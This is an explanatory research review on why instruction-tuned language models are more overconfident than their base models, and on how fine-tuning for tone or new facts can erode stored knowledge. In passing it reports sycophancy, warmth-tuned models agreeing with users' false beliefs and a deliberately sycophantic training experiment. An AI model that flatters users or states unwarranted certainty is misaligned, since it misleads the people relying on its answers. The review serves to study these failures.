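Instruct models are much more confident in their answers than the base models they come from, but on tests of factual knowledge they are often only slightly more accurate, or even less accurate. Researchers have found this many times in token confidence, the probability a model assigns to its answer. Results for stated confidence are conflicting. But nearly all of this evidence compares a base model with a finished assistant, and training changes many things besides tone.

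### How much confidence rises

OpenAI reported as early as 2023 that GPT-4 became less calibrated after RLHF, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recount. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, measured the effect in two newer families of open models. They compared each base model with the developer's instruct version on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question instead of four.

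| Model | Base accuracy | Instruct accuracy | Base ECE | Instruct ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1% | 32.8% | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

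Accuracy changed by at most three points in every model, while ECE rose more than fivefold. The instruct version of Gemma-3-12B was right 39.8% of the time, and its confidence was off by 53 points on average. If it was overconfident at every level of confidence, as seems likely with a gap that large, its average confidence was about 93%.

The same sum gives about 94% for the 4B model and 96% for the 27B one. So the larger Gemma models have a lower ECE because they get more questions right, and there is no sign that they are less confident.

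On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy fell from 34.7% to 33.6%, and its ECE rose from 0.05 to 0.60.

Calibration can get worse even when training makes a model better at the task. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, training raised Gemma-3-12B's accuracy from 54.3% to 63.3%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.02 to 0.33 because its confidence grew much more than its accuracy. Hu and colleagues recover part of the lost calibration by averaging the weights of the base and instruct models.

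### Which stage of training raises it

To prevent this, a developer would need to know at which stage of training it happens. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-7B, an early open base model, one stage at a time. For SFT they used either Alpaca, a set of examples written by an OpenAI model, or OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. They then applied RLHF to the model trained on Alpaca. They measured ECE on MMLU, on ordinary text, and on Wikipedia passages where the model had to supply the first token of a name.

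SFT generally made calibration worse, and more so with each pass through the data. RLHF caused no significant further harm. Zhu and colleagues therefore blame SFT, which they call instruction tuning.

He et al. found a different result in two other models. A Llama model's confidence on MMLU rose during SFT and again during the reinforcement learning that followed. In Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral 7B, confidence stayed the same during SFT and jumped during DPO. The SFT version of Mistral was the only aligned model they examined that kept its base model's calibration.

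The way Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF may explain part of the disagreement. They used LoRA for that stage to save computation, and their SFT experiments show that LoRA harms calibration much less than training all the weights. The model had already been fine-tuned on Alpaca for three epochs, so it was overconfident before RLHF began. The reward model was trained on rankings from GPT-4, so the experiment can't show what it would have learned from human rankings. Human ratings may well add to the problem, since some reward models give higher scores to confident answers whether or not they are right.

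The choice of SFT examples also mattered. OpenAssistant harmed calibration less than Alpaca did, and after one epoch it had even improved LLaMA's calibration on MMLU, though the gain disappeared with further training. Zhu and colleagues credit the variety of the volunteers' writing, and say that many of these examples have a strong personal or emotional character, while Alpaca's are much more alike. This is only weak evidence against the idea that expressive training text is bad for calibration in itself, because the two datasets differ in authorship and subject as well as in style.

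It seems, then, that no single training stage is always responsible. In *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, Oh and Hwang (2024) ranked seven open models by how much calibration each had lost, and the order was nearly the same on every test. OLMo-7B always lost the most and Qwen2-72B the least. Oh and Hwang think these differences most likely come from the data and algorithms each developer used.

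### Measuring confidence differently

Oh and Hwang tested whether calibration really gets worse and found that the answer depends on how it is measured. They first took a model's confidence from the probability of each option's full text. By ordinary ECE, some instruct models were then better calibrated than their base models, including Llama-3-8B on the humanities questions in MMLU.

They then switched to a stricter measure, static calibration error, which also accounts for the model's confidence in the options it did not choose. In the cases where ECE had improved, this error rose or barely changed. Finally, they read confidence from each option's letter instead of its text, and the error rose for every model on every test.

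Answer letters are a good choice for measuring confidence because they don't overlap, whereas the full texts of an MMLU question's four options can share most of their tokens, such as when they give the same number of kilograms with different exponents. But He et al. and Sanz-Guerrero et al. also read confidence from letters, so these studies agree partly because they share a method. The method also differs greatly from a conversation, where people don't see the probabilities a model assigns to answer letters.

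Stated confidence is closer to what users see than token confidence is. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared base and instruct versions of three models on three multiple-choice tests. They recorded the probability each model gave its chosen answer (token confidence), then showed the model that answer and asked for its confidence as a percentage (stated confidence). The expected calibration error (ECE) of token confidence was higher for the instruct version in all nine comparisons. The instruct version also stated higher confidence in all nine, but the ECE of its stated confidence was lower in six.

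The Llama-3.1-8B results show that more confidence can mean better calibration. ARC-Easy contains grade-school science questions, and CommonsenseQA contains questions about everyday life.

| Test | Version | Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Base | 82.2% | 49.2% | 0.33 |
| ARC-Easy | Instruct | 82.2% | 90.4% | 0.09 |
| CommonsenseQA | Base | 70.8% | 46.8% | 0.24 |
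| CommonsenseQA | Instruct | 75.9% | 91.1% | 0.16 |
| MMLU | Base | 64.1% | 48.2% | 0.17 |
| MMLU | Instruct | 68.4% | 91.8% | 0.24 |

The base model's stated confidence is about 48% on every test, and the instruct model's is about 91%. The instruct model's figure is closer to actual accuracy on ARC-Easy, where the questions are easy, but further from it on MMLU. Neither version's confidence seems to vary much with the difficulty of the questions, so the improvement on ARC-Easy is mostly luck. The base model's 48% may also mean very little, because a base model asked for a percentage is just continuing a text.

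Chat models in general have trouble matching their confidence to a task's difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that their stated confidence was too high on logic puzzles from a law school admission test and too low on some other tasks. In one set of answers, stated confidence was 80.5% when the true probability was 92%. Ordinary chat models gave their confidence as a multiple of five in 91.4% of reports, compared with 61.1% for models trained to reason at length.

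Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked models for their confidence, and the instruct versions did worse than the base versions every time. The two studies' results probably differ because Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the answer the model had chosen, which was usually right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options in turn, three of which are always wrong. A model that gives 91% confidence for every answer does reasonably well under the first procedure and terribly under the second.

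### The chat template and the model's own answers

An instruct model normally receives its input inside a chat template, a set of fixed markers that label each message as the user's or the assistant's. Almost everyone who measured an instruct model's calibration had used the template, so the template itself might have been causing the overconfidence. To separate its effect from that of the training, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave six instruct models the MMLU questions once as plain text, as they had for the base models, and once inside the template.

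| Model | Base ECE | Instruct ECE, plain text | Instruct ECE, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, the training added 13.1 points of ECE and raised accuracy by 3.7 points, while the template added another 2.7 points of ECE and 1.1 of accuracy. Most of the calibration loss therefore comes from changes to the weights, and a user can't undo it by avoiding the chat format. The effect of training varied widely between models, adding 2 points of ECE to Llama 3.1 70B and 32 to Gemma 3 4B.

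These figures are lower than those of Hu and colleagues partly because MMLU is easier than MMLU-Pro, and partly because this ECE covers all four options. A model that gives nearly all its probability to one wrong option still correctly gives almost none to the other two wrong options.

The template's effect was less consistent when the researchers asked models directly for their confidence. They used three methods: reading the probability of "true" when they asked whether an answer was correct, requesting a percentage, and offering a scale from "very low" to "very high". Across the six models and three methods, the template worsened calibration in 12 cases and improved it slightly or clearly in 6.

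This led Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues to the more specific idea that models assign more confidence to an answer when it appears to be their own. For each question, they placed each option in either the assistant's message or the user's and asked how likely it was to be correct. Every model assigned more confidence to an option when it was in the assistant's message than when it was in the user's. The average difference was 16 points for the probability of "true", 18 for percentages and 27 for the verbal scale.

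The researchers inserted all four options as the model's "own" answers, including ones it would never have picked, so the model can't be relying on a memory of having worked the answer out. It seems to treat an answer in the assistant's message as if there must have been grounds for it. Some wrong options got close to 0% when they came from the user and up to 60% when they came from the assistant.

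The percentage prompts also differ slightly in wording, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other. This could account for some of the gap, but it would still be an effect of ownership.

The bias also appeared in GPT-5.2, at 8 to 22 points depending on the method, and in tests without multiple choice. Sycophancy should produce the opposite bias, with the model rating the user's answer higher than its own.

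Developers can improve calibration by copying the model's answer into a new user message and asking the model how likely it is to be correct. This requires a second query but no retraining. On MMLU, it lowered ECE by an average of 10 to 26 points, depending on how the researchers asked.

The repaired confidence is still too high. Only one of a question's four options is correct, so confidence in them should add up to 100%. The totals ranged from 198% to 315% when the answers came from the assistant, and from 135% to 243% when they came from the user. The remedy also leaves the original reply unchanged, so a user who has already read "Absolutely!" benefits only if the developer displays the repaired figure.

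The remedy might also work less well on a warm model, because it depends on the model questioning the user's answers. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth fine-tuning makes models agree with users' false beliefs more often, so a warm model might be as confident in the user's answers as in its own.

### What temperature scaling can repair

Temperature scaling is a simpler correction that works on token confidence. A model gives each option *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, and the usual formula turns these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same positive number *T*:

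$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At *T* = 1 the probabilities don't change. A higher *T* brings them closer together, which suits an overconfident model, and a *T* below 1 pushes them apart. To choose *T*, a developer takes questions with known answers and finds the value that gives the correct answers the highest probability overall.

Suppose a model gives Sydney 90%, Canberra 9% and Melbourne 1% as the capital of Australia. With *T* = 2.5, these become about 64%, 25% and 11%. The wrong answer, Sydney, is now less probable but still ranks first. Dividing all the scores by the same number can't change their order, so the top answer stays the same at any temperature. For the same reason, temperature scaling can bring ECE close to zero without changing accuracy.

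*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls the method the simplest and most effective correction of its kind, and cites a 2017 study by Guo and colleagues in which it matched or beat more complicated ones. It works best when a model is overconfident to a similar degree on every topic. Because it applies one number to all questions, a developer can't use it to lower the model's confidence about medicine without also lowering its confidence about geography.

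He and colleagues had this problem with Llama-2-Chat 70B. They had only five questions per task to choose *T* from, and on some tasks the result was worse than no correction. A fixed temperature of 2.5 did better, though the best value varied widely between tasks. Their own method chooses *T* to bring the chat model's probabilities as close as possible to the base model's, measured by KL divergence. It improved calibration on every task they tried, but it requires the base model, which companies that sell access to a chatbot seldom release.

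Average calibration can improve while behaviour on the questions that matter gets worse. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) applied temperature scaling, with *T* below 1, to models that look for disease in X-rays. Confidence in wrong predictions rose in all four settings, which ECE alone would not have shown. Overconfident chat models need a *T* above 1, which instead makes them less sure of their correct answers as well as their mistakes.

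For a model fine-tuned for conversational style, the main limitation of this correction is that it applies to probabilities the user never sees. Even perfect scaling of the answer-letter probabilities won't stop the model from writing "it's definitely Sydney" in its reply.

### The missing test of tone alone

The studies that compare base and instruct models can't show how much of the overconfidence comes from tone. The training between the two versions of Gemma-3-12B changed the model's tone, but it also taught the model to follow instructions and to behave like an assistant in many other ways. The trained model's ECE of 0.53 reflects all of these changes. The experiments that did isolate tone didn't measure confidence. Ibrahim and colleagues counted errors, and Shi and colleagues didn't score any of their eleven tests for calibration.

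Searches of research preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that measured ECE or stated confidence before and after fine-tuning for tone alone. The closest is *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026), which trained Qwen3-8B to be sycophantic and to sound certain. The training used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. Each prompt contained a wrong answer. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with it, lost 1 for contradicting it and earned 0.2 for hedging, with up to 0.5 extra for words that express certainty. A second copy of the model had plain SFT on 3,000 correct TriviaQA answers.

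Sahoo then tested all three versions on 1,000 MMLU questions, reading confidence from the letters.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | 95% interval for ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 |
| Plain SFT | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 |
| Sycophantic | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 |

The results show no collapse, despite the paper's title. The increase from 0.097 to 0.103 is well within chance (*p* = 0.38). The intervals are wide enough to allow for a real rise of a few points, but they rule out a rise anywhere near as large as those Hu and colleagues found.

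The training may have been too weak. Before it began, Qwen3-8B corrected the planted error in two of three sample prompts, and a penalty for moving away from the original model further limited how much training could change it. Sahoo expects longer training to do more damage.

Even a strong result would have been hard to apply to tone, because the experiment rewarded agreement with falsehoods, which a request for a friendlier voice doesn't do. But the experiment also rewarded confident language directly, so if teaching a model to sound certain easily made its underlying probabilities more extreme, the results should probably have shown some sign of it.

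Sahoo also tried matrix scaling, a more flexible method than temperature scaling. It can combine the scores of different options and so change which one scores highest. Matrix scaling cut the sycophantic model's ECE from 0.107 to 0.042 on the 800 questions not used for fitting. The plain SFT model's ECE was 0.037, and Sahoo attributes the remaining gap to lasting damage from the sycophantic reward. That is hard to accept, since the untouched model ended up at 0.060, worse than both.

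An older experiment by He and colleagues says more about why a change of style might or might not matter. They wanted to know whether overconfidence comes from learning how to answer or from learning what to answer. They wrote a model's probability for a response *y* to a question *x* as a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x)$$

*F* is the form of the response, such as starting with "(A)". The first factor is how likely the model is to choose this answer when it uses that form, and the second is how likely it is to use that form. A base model may give "(A)" a low probability only because it is more likely to start with a sentence.

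Researchers trained Llama 7B on an easy task, picking out a given English word from four options. In one run, only the opening bracket counted toward the loss, so the model learned only the form of the answer. In another, only the letter counted. They then tested both models on MMLU, an unrelated benchmark. The model trained on the bracket had about the same accuracy, confidence and ECE as the base model given examples of the format, while the model trained on the letters became overconfident. DPO gave the same pattern, and overconfidence was worst after DPO on pairs that differed only in the choice of letter.

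This suggests that a model can learn a new form without becoming more confident in its facts, but that practice at giving answers, even trivial ones, makes it more confident about everything. Ordinary tone fine-tuning involves both new form and practice at answering, since the factual words in a warm response also count toward the loss, though their gradients are usually small. The first result may also not apply to tone fine-tuning, because a bracket is a much smaller change than a new personality.

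Studies of fine-tuning for other purposes don't settle the question either. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared 216 combinations of dataset, model and confidence measure before and after SFT, and found that calibration could change substantially. Calibration and the best choice of confidence measure also changed from one pass through the data to the next. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) found that fine-tuning generally made calibration worse. After standard SFT on one task, the Brier score of stated confidence on TruthfulQA rose by 14.7 points, though a drop in accuracy could explain some of that increase.

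The missing test would take little extra work. Ibrahim and colleagues have already tested their warm models on MMLU, and Shi and colleagues have tested theirs on the multiple-choice version of MedQA. For the open models, they would only need to record the probabilities of the answer letters and then ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. If the stated percentages rose but the letter probabilities didn't, warmth training would have changed only how sure the model sounds. If both rose without a matching gain in accuracy, the training would also have changed the probabilities underlying the model's factual answers.

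## How can a tone update damage stored facts?

The same weights produce a language model's tone and its factual answers, so training meant for one can disturb the other. Researchers have two main explanations for how this could happen. In gradient interference, the weight changes that make a model friendlier also make its factual answers worse, whatever the training responses are about. In interference between stored facts, the training responses contain facts that are new to the model, and learning them corrupts similar facts it already had.

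Experiments that train models on new knowledge support both accounts. Nobody appears to have tested either account directly on tone. If the account based on stored facts is right, restating familiar facts in a friendlier voice should do little harm.

### What one training step does to the loss on facts

The formula for gradient interference given earlier comes from a Taylor expansion. One step of tone training, at learning rate η, moves the weights from θ to θ − η*g*_tone, and the factual loss becomes:

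$$L_{\text{fact}}(\theta-\eta g_{\text{tone}}) = L_{\text{fact}}(\theta)-\eta\, g_{\text{fact}}\cdot g_{\text{tone}}+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_{\text{tone}}^{\top}Hg_{\text{tone}}+\dots$$

*H* is the curvature of the factual loss, or how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. When η is very small, η² is far smaller, so the terms from *H* onward are negligible. The factual loss therefore changes by about −η times the dot product of the two gradients, so it rises when the dot product is negative.

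Suppose a model has two weights. The gradient of its factual loss is (0.6, 0.8), the gradient of its tone loss is (1, −1), and the learning rate is 0.1. A step that reduces the tone loss lowers the first weight by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. Lowering the first weight cuts the factual loss by 0.06, but raising the second adds 0.08, so the factual loss rises by 0.02. Multiplying the dot product of the two gradients by the negative learning rate gives the same result, −0.1 × (0.6 − 0.8) = 0.02. The tone loss falls by about 0.2, so a developer who tracks only the tone loss would miss the rise in factual loss.

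This is a first-order approximation, which assumes the loss changes at a constant rate over the step. If the curvature in this example were 10 in every direction, the squared term that the approximation leaves out would add 0.1, five times as much as the dot product does. At a learning rate of 0.01, it would add 0.001, half as much as the dot product.

The approximation is weakest for facts the model already predicts with high confidence. Their gradients are close to zero, and so are their dot products with any other gradient, so one step of tone training barely affects them. Many steps could still damage them, because the gradients change as the weights move. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models were trained for at least 200 steps, judging by the dataset and batch sizes. Most fine-tuning also uses Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight separately, so the raw gradients only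 roughly indicate how the weights will change.

### Do conflicting gradients predict which facts a model forgets?

In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested the formula on five small Qwen and Llama models. They gave each model multiple-choice questions, trained it only on the ones it got wrong, and checked which of the others it could no longer answer correctly. On a sample of MMLU, Qwen2.5 7B first answered 1,101 questions correctly and 454 incorrectly. After training, it got 127 of the 454 right, but it also got 193 of the 1,101 wrong.

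For each question the model had known, Yang and colleagues computed the dot product between the question's gradient and the gradient of the training questions. They ranked the questions with negative dot products by magnitude and compared the top third with the bottom third. The table shows how many questions two of the models forgot in each third. ARC-Challenge is the harder counterpart to ARC-Easy.

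| Model | Test | Forgotten, weakly negative third | Forgotten, strongly negative third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU | 3 | 120 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MedQA | 3 | 116 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ARC-Challenge | 0 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CommonsenseQA | 0 | 40 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 0 | 83 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MedQA | 28 | 32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ARC-Challenge | 1 | 73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | CommonsenseQA | 0 | 34 |

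The strongly negative third had more forgotten questions in all 20 combinations of model and test, usually far more. The numbers were nearly equal only for Llama 3.2 3B on MedQA.

A negative dot product alone doesn't mean that a model will forget a fact. The percentages in the paper imply that about 1,000 of the 1,101 MMLU questions had one, and Qwen2.5 7B still answered most of those correctly after training. The loss on a question can rise a lot before another option becomes more probable than the right one.

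The ranking also mixes the angle between two gradients with their lengths, because a dot product depends on both. A question that a model only just gets right has a longer gradient than one it answers with near certainty, so many questions may have landed in the strongly negative third because the model was already unsure of them. Any disturbance can easily make a model get such questions wrong. Comparing questions that the model had answered with equal confidence would separate the effect of the angle from that of low confidence.

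When Yang and colleagues froze the weights whose gradients conflicted, Qwen2.5 7B still correctly answered every question it had answered correctly before fine-tuning. They used those same questions to decide which weights to freeze, so the result is close to what the mathematics guarantees, but it does show that the conflict caused the forgetting.

All of this training was on new knowledge rather than tone. It was also unusual in that every example contradicted the model's preferred answer, which a warm rewrite of a correct response doesn't do. The conflict that Yang and colleagues found could be much weaker in tone data, or absent.

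Searches of research preprints found no study that has computed the dot product between gradients from tone data and gradients from factual questions. The closest work is by Cheung and Yang, who studied activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They estimated one direction in the activations associated with warmth and another associated with compliance, and measured the cosine of the angle between them. If the two directions were closely aligned, making a model warmer would also make it more compliant. The cosine fell after fine-tuning in all four of their models, sharply in Llama-3.1-8B and only a little in Mistral and Qwen. Their measurement concerns safety rather than facts, and a direction in the activations differs from a gradient.

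Part of a warm response's gradient comes from the facts in it. To estimate the part due to tone, a researcher could compute the gradient for a plain version of the same response and subtract it from the warm response's gradient.

### What happens when a model learns new facts?

Research on the other account began with a common worry that supervised fine-tuning might teach a model to make things up if the example responses contain facts it never learned in pretraining. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the first controlled test of this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google.

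They first had to establish what the model knew. They took questions about people, places and works from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked each one many times with different worked examples in the prompt. If the model never produced the right answer, they labelled the fact Unknown. They divided the rest into three grades, according to how reliably the right answer was the model's top choice:

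- **HighlyKnown:** it always was.
- **MaybeKnown:** it sometimes was.
- **WeaklyKnown:** it never was, but it turned up when the model sampled at random.

They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different proportions of Unknown facts. The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. After 5 to 10 passes through the data, when accuracy on new questions peaked, it had learned few of the Unknown facts, and removing them from the training data made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen.

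A simple equation fitted the results well:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

*K* is the share of training facts that are Known and that the model now answers correctly, and *U* is the same for Unknown facts. If half the training facts are Unknown and the model has learned only the Known half, the equation gives 40.6% accuracy. Once the model has also learned the Unknown half, accuracy drops to 36.4%. For kinds of fact that did not appear in the training, the effect of *U* was smaller but still negative, at −3.0.

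The damage extended to facts the model had recalled reliably before fine-tuning. A model trained only on Unknown facts answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% at the end of training. A model trained only on HighlyKnown facts barely changed, going from 98.7% to 98.4%.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) treat hallucination after fine-tuning as a form of forgetting. They count an answer as a hallucination only if the model had answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. Most of their results come from Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights.

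They trained the model on 8,000 HighlyKnown facts, which teach it the question-and-answer format, and 8,000 Unknown ones. They held out a third set, also HighlyKnown, so any fall in accuracy on it means that the model has lost something it used to have.

In the first one or two passes of training, the model learned the format, and accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93%. Then it began to learn the Unknown facts, and held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points, to 78%. When Kaplan and colleagues left the Unknown facts out, held-out accuracy did not fall this way and finished at about 96%. The damage to well-known facts therefore came from learning the new ones, not from fine-tuning itself. The same pattern appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which ended 11 or 12 points below copies trained only on known facts.

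Less secure knowledge suffered more. On MaybeKnown facts, accuracy fell from about 64% to 43%.

Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the small Qwen model on more ordinary data, 15,000 examples from Alpaca, where facts turn up incidentally in the responses. Accuracy on held-out facts rose from 82.1% to 86.9% over three passes, then fell to 79.5% by the fifth. They report a loss of 7.4 points, measured from the peak. Measured from the model's accuracy before training, the loss is only 2.6 points, or about six of the 229 test questions, which could easily be chance.

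### Why do new facts disturb old ones?

Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations. The behaviour cloning explanation is that the model learns to answer whether or not it has grounds to, because every training example it copies has a confident answer, including those about facts it doesn't know. The capacity explanation is that a model has limited room for facts, and new ones displace old ones as it fills up. The overlap explanation is that a model represents similar things in similar ways, so changing its answer about one place also shifts its answers about similar places.

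To tell these apart, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Half of their experiments used name-like places, which they made by combining pieces of real names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. The others used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They trained the model on between a thousand and a million of these facts, with the same wording and settings for both kinds of place.

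| Explanation | Name-like places | Random identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Forgetting | The same amount |
| Capacity | Forgetting that grows with the number of facts | The same growth |
| Overlap | Forgetting that grows with the number of facts | Little forgetting at any number |

The model learned every invented fact in both conditions, but its accuracy on held-out facts dropped by 39 points with a million name-like places and by no more than 4 with a million random identifiers. When Kaplan and colleagues also replaced the countries with invented names or identifiers, accuracy still dropped by 38 to 41 points with name-like places and by about 4 with random identifiers.

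They then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place with pieces of an identifier. Before any training, they measured how similar the model's internal representation of each kind was to those of real cities, where 1 means identical. They trained on 10,000 facts of each kind.

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Points lost on held-out facts |
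|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Forgetting rose at every step as the new facts became more similar to the old ones, which is hard to explain by limited capacity. A model running out of room should lose old facts whatever the new ones look like. This model also probably wasn't close to full. Naming one of about 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, so a million such answers take less than 8 million bits, and the model has 1.5 billion weights.

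Behaviour cloning is harder to dismiss. The results rule out a habit of guessing equally about everything, but a model could also learn a narrower habit of guessing a country whenever a name looks like a slightly unfamiliar town. Training on Bergadena would then affect answers about real towns, while training on identifiers would affect only answers about other identifiers. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that their results don't fit a purely behavioural account, and this seems right.

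Changes inside the model also fit the overlap explanation. Kaplan and colleagues tracked how far the representations of held-out places moved during training. In the first pass they moved by about 5% in every condition, presumably because the model was learning the format. They moved no further with random identifiers but reached about 11% with name-like places, and the forgetting came with that extra movement. The initial shift has some relevance to tone because it suggests that a model's representations can adjust to a new way of answering without losing well-known facts.

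### Facts in an associative memory

Kaplan and colleagues explain the effect of overlap with a simplified model of how facts are stored. Each subject *x*, such as Milan, has a key *k*ₓ, a list of numbers that represents it inside the network. Each answer *y*, such as Italy, has an output direction *u*ᵧ. The memory is a single matrix *W*, a sum over all stored facts that pairs each key with the direction of its answer. The score for an answer is then

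$$s_y(x)=u_y^{\top}Wk_x$$

and the model gives the answer with the highest score. One training step on a new fact, with subject *j* and answer *a*, adds

$$\Delta W=\eta\,(u_a-\bar u)\,k_j^{\top}$$

where *ū* is the average of the answer directions, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. To see what this does to an old fact about subject *h*, multiply the change by the old key. The score of any answer *y* for the old subject changes by

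$$\eta\;\langle u_y,\,u_a-\bar u\rangle\;\langle k_j,\,k_h\rangle$$

The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan, in proportion to how much the keys for Bergadena and Milan overlap. Teaching it that Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece produces an equally strong update, but has little effect on Milan because the two keys overlap little.

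One such push is tiny, and a model has to learn many new facts before they add up. Under some further assumptions, Kaplan and colleagues get a rough formula for the chance of losing an old fact:

$$\Pr[\text{forget } h]\approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right)$$

Here *m*ₕ is the right answer's lead before training, *d* is the number of dimensions in a key, and *S*ₕ is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old key and each new key. The function *g* decreases as its argument grows, so a large lead protects a fact, while many new facts with similar keys endanger it. This explains why more name-like places cause more forgetting, and why MaybeKnown facts, whose lead is presumably small, suffered most.

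The formula can rank the conditions but can't predict the size of the losses, and Kaplan and colleagues call their account qualitative. Based on the measured similarities, the squared overlap with real cities is about 2.5 times as large for a name-like place as for a random identifier. But name-like places caused five times as much forgetting as random identifiers at 10,000 facts, and about ten times or more at a million. The similarity of 0.45 for random identifiers is also not negligible, though much of it may be common to any two inputs and unrelated to cities.

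In this memory, the overlap between keys also affects the gradient conflict in the earlier formula. The dot product of the gradients for two facts equals the overlap of their keys times a second number, which depends on the errors in the model's answers. The error for each possible answer is the probability the model gives it, minus 1 if it is the answer in the training data.

Take a model that knows only three countries, whose output directions are at right angles and have length 1.

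| | Italy | Greece | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for Bergadena | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Errors if training says Greece | 0.60 | −0.90 | 0.30 |
| Probabilities for Milan | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Errors, since the answer is Italy | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Multiplying the two rows of errors entry by entry and adding the products gives −0.06 − 0.045 + 0.015 = −0.09. If the keys overlap by 0.7, the dot product of the gradients is −0.063, and a step that teaches the model about Bergadena raises its loss on Milan. If the keys don't overlap, the dot product is zero and the step doesn't raise the loss on Milan.

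### Similar names or similar wording?

Kaplan and colleagues call the overlap in their experiments semantic, which seems at first to conflict with an earlier study. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that errors spread between questions with similar wording, and that similar meaning had little effect.

Dang and colleagues invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject. They used further pretraining to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts about 2,000 of them and left out the other 1,000. Then they fine-tuned the model on questions about some of these people and tested it on others it had learned about in pretraining but had not seen in fine-tuning.

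To compare the effects of wording and meaning, they wrote variants of each reasoning question. Some changed the question's meaning but kept most of its words, and others reworded it without changing its meaning. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost on each variant after training on the original question with unknown people rather than known ones.

| Wording | Meaning | Share of words in common | Points lost |
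|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 1.00 | 25.6 |
| Similar | Same | 0.97 | 18.8 |
| Similar | Different | 0.89 | 16.6 |
| Different | Same | 0.62 | 6.7 |
| Different | Different | 0.52 | 5.9 |

Changing the wording made a difference of ten points or more, compared with only about two points for changing the meaning while keeping the wording similar. The variant with the changed meaning also had slightly fewer words in common.

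Dang and colleagues changed the words around the name in the question, while Kaplan and colleagues changed the name itself. Their results are compatible, and Kaplan's may even be an example of Dang's. Bergadena has no meaning of its own, and it resembles a real city because it is made from the same word pieces. Replacing those pieces reduces the similarity in both spelling and the model's representations, so Kaplan's experiment doesn't show which of them matters. A fairer test of meaning would use invented cities whose names share no pieces with real ones, in a model that had already learned from other text that they were cities.

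The safest reading is that learning a new fact damages old facts that the model represents similarly, and that much of this similarity is in the wording.

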